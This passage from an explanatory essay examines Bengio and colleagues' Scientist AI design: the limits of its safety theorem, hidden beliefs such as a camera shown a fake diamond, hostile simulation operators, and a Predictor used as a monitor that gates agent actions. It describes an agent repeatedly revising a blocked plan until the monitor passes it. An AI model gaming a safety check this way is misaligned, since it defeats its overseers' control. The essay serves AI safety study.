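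R is also hard to determine for Predictors accurate enough to be useful. Networks with random starting values predict badly, so almost none fall in the bands with low loss, and a tester who drew networks at random would almost never find a good one to examine. In those bands, R depends on how many of the systems that predict very well are plain predictors and how many are something else, which is the question Hubinger and colleagues asked.

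The case for a small C is that consequence-invariant training, unlike training on users' clicks, gives no signal towards dangerous Predictors, so any concentration on them would have to be accidental. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, but it doesn't establish how large C is. The theorem only assumes that C is finite, and an accidental link between low loss and danger could make it large.

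A simpler result in the appendix does not require C to be small. As the Predictor approaches the posterior, the system becomes as safe as one that uses the posterior itself. This requires enough computing power to get close to the posterior, and the posterior's own answers must stay within the overall limit on harm.

Both results measure harm by the posterior rather than by what would actually happen. If nothing in the data suggests that a compound is poisonous, a Predictor that recommends it doesn't count as dangerous. The theorem doesn't cover uncoordinated honest mistakes of this kind, deliberate misuse, or questions designed to trick the system.

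### Hidden beliefs and hostile explanations

A system might have information that its answers don't reveal. In an example that Hubinger and colleagues take from earlier work, a predictor trained on camera images predicts that the camera will show a diamond in its vault. The image would look the same if a thief had taken the diamond and put a screen showing it in front of the camera. For the Predictor, Bengio and colleagues address this problem with the Explainer, which must state in words reasons that fit together and support the conclusion. They accept that this only partly solves the problem, because beliefs that the network can't express in words could remain hidden.

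Hubinger and colleagues also warn that a general inductor might give real weight to the possibility that its data come from a simulation, whose operators could change events at any moment. A hostile future AI might run many such simulations to influence the inductor's present predictions. For this reason, Hubinger and colleagues prefer a predictor with a fixed idea of its camera as a physical device. Scientist AI's target, a posterior over explanations written as programs of any length, looks more like the general inductor. Recording the source and date of every claim may tie the Predictor to a physical camera, but it doesn't rule out explanations in which the data come from a simulation.

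Bengio and colleagues reply to a broader version of this objection. If the posterior came to favour an explanation involving a hostile agent, people could discover this by asking the Predictor to explain its data. The Predictor would also predict that the agent will do harm, which should make the release check stricter. This reply works for an agent that is predicted to act in the world through the Predictor's answers. It works less well for imagined operators who only alter the data, since their influence could distort the harm estimates the check relies on.

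### Using the Predictor to supervise agents

Gwern's argument that agents will outcompete tools applies here too. Bengio and colleagues answer it by having the scaffold or a separate AI agent search databases, run programs and make plans, while the Predictor only estimates probabilities. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, give the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. The Predictor estimates how likely the patch is to fix the flaw, interrupt an essential service or create a new weakness. The surrounding code then allows the patch, blocks it or refers it to a person.

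The theorem covers neither the agent in this arrangement nor the Predictor's honest mistakes, which are more dangerous here than when a person asks the questions. A person would encounter those mistakes only by chance. An agent that keeps revising a blocked plan until one version passes is searching for plans that the Predictor rates as safe, and the Predictor will have underestimated the danger of some of them. Lu and Bengio would therefore add other safeguards, including independent checks, limits on the agent's permissions and monitoring that the agent can't detect.

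Bengio and colleagues also leave open what happens when several Predictors interact, which was the situation that undermined the counterfactual oracle.

Their paper reports no experiments. It proposes testing the theorem's assumptions by searching for dangerous Predictors among those with similar training loss. Finding many would refute the claim that R is small, but finding none would not confirm it. The full design can't start from an existing language model, because such models have already learned from text that wasn't rewritten as claims. Bengio and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning an existing model on rewritten data could still provide some evidence about the approach. In September 2026, Lu and Bengio still described Scientist AI as a set of design requirements, and in November Be Giant reported that researchers were still building it.
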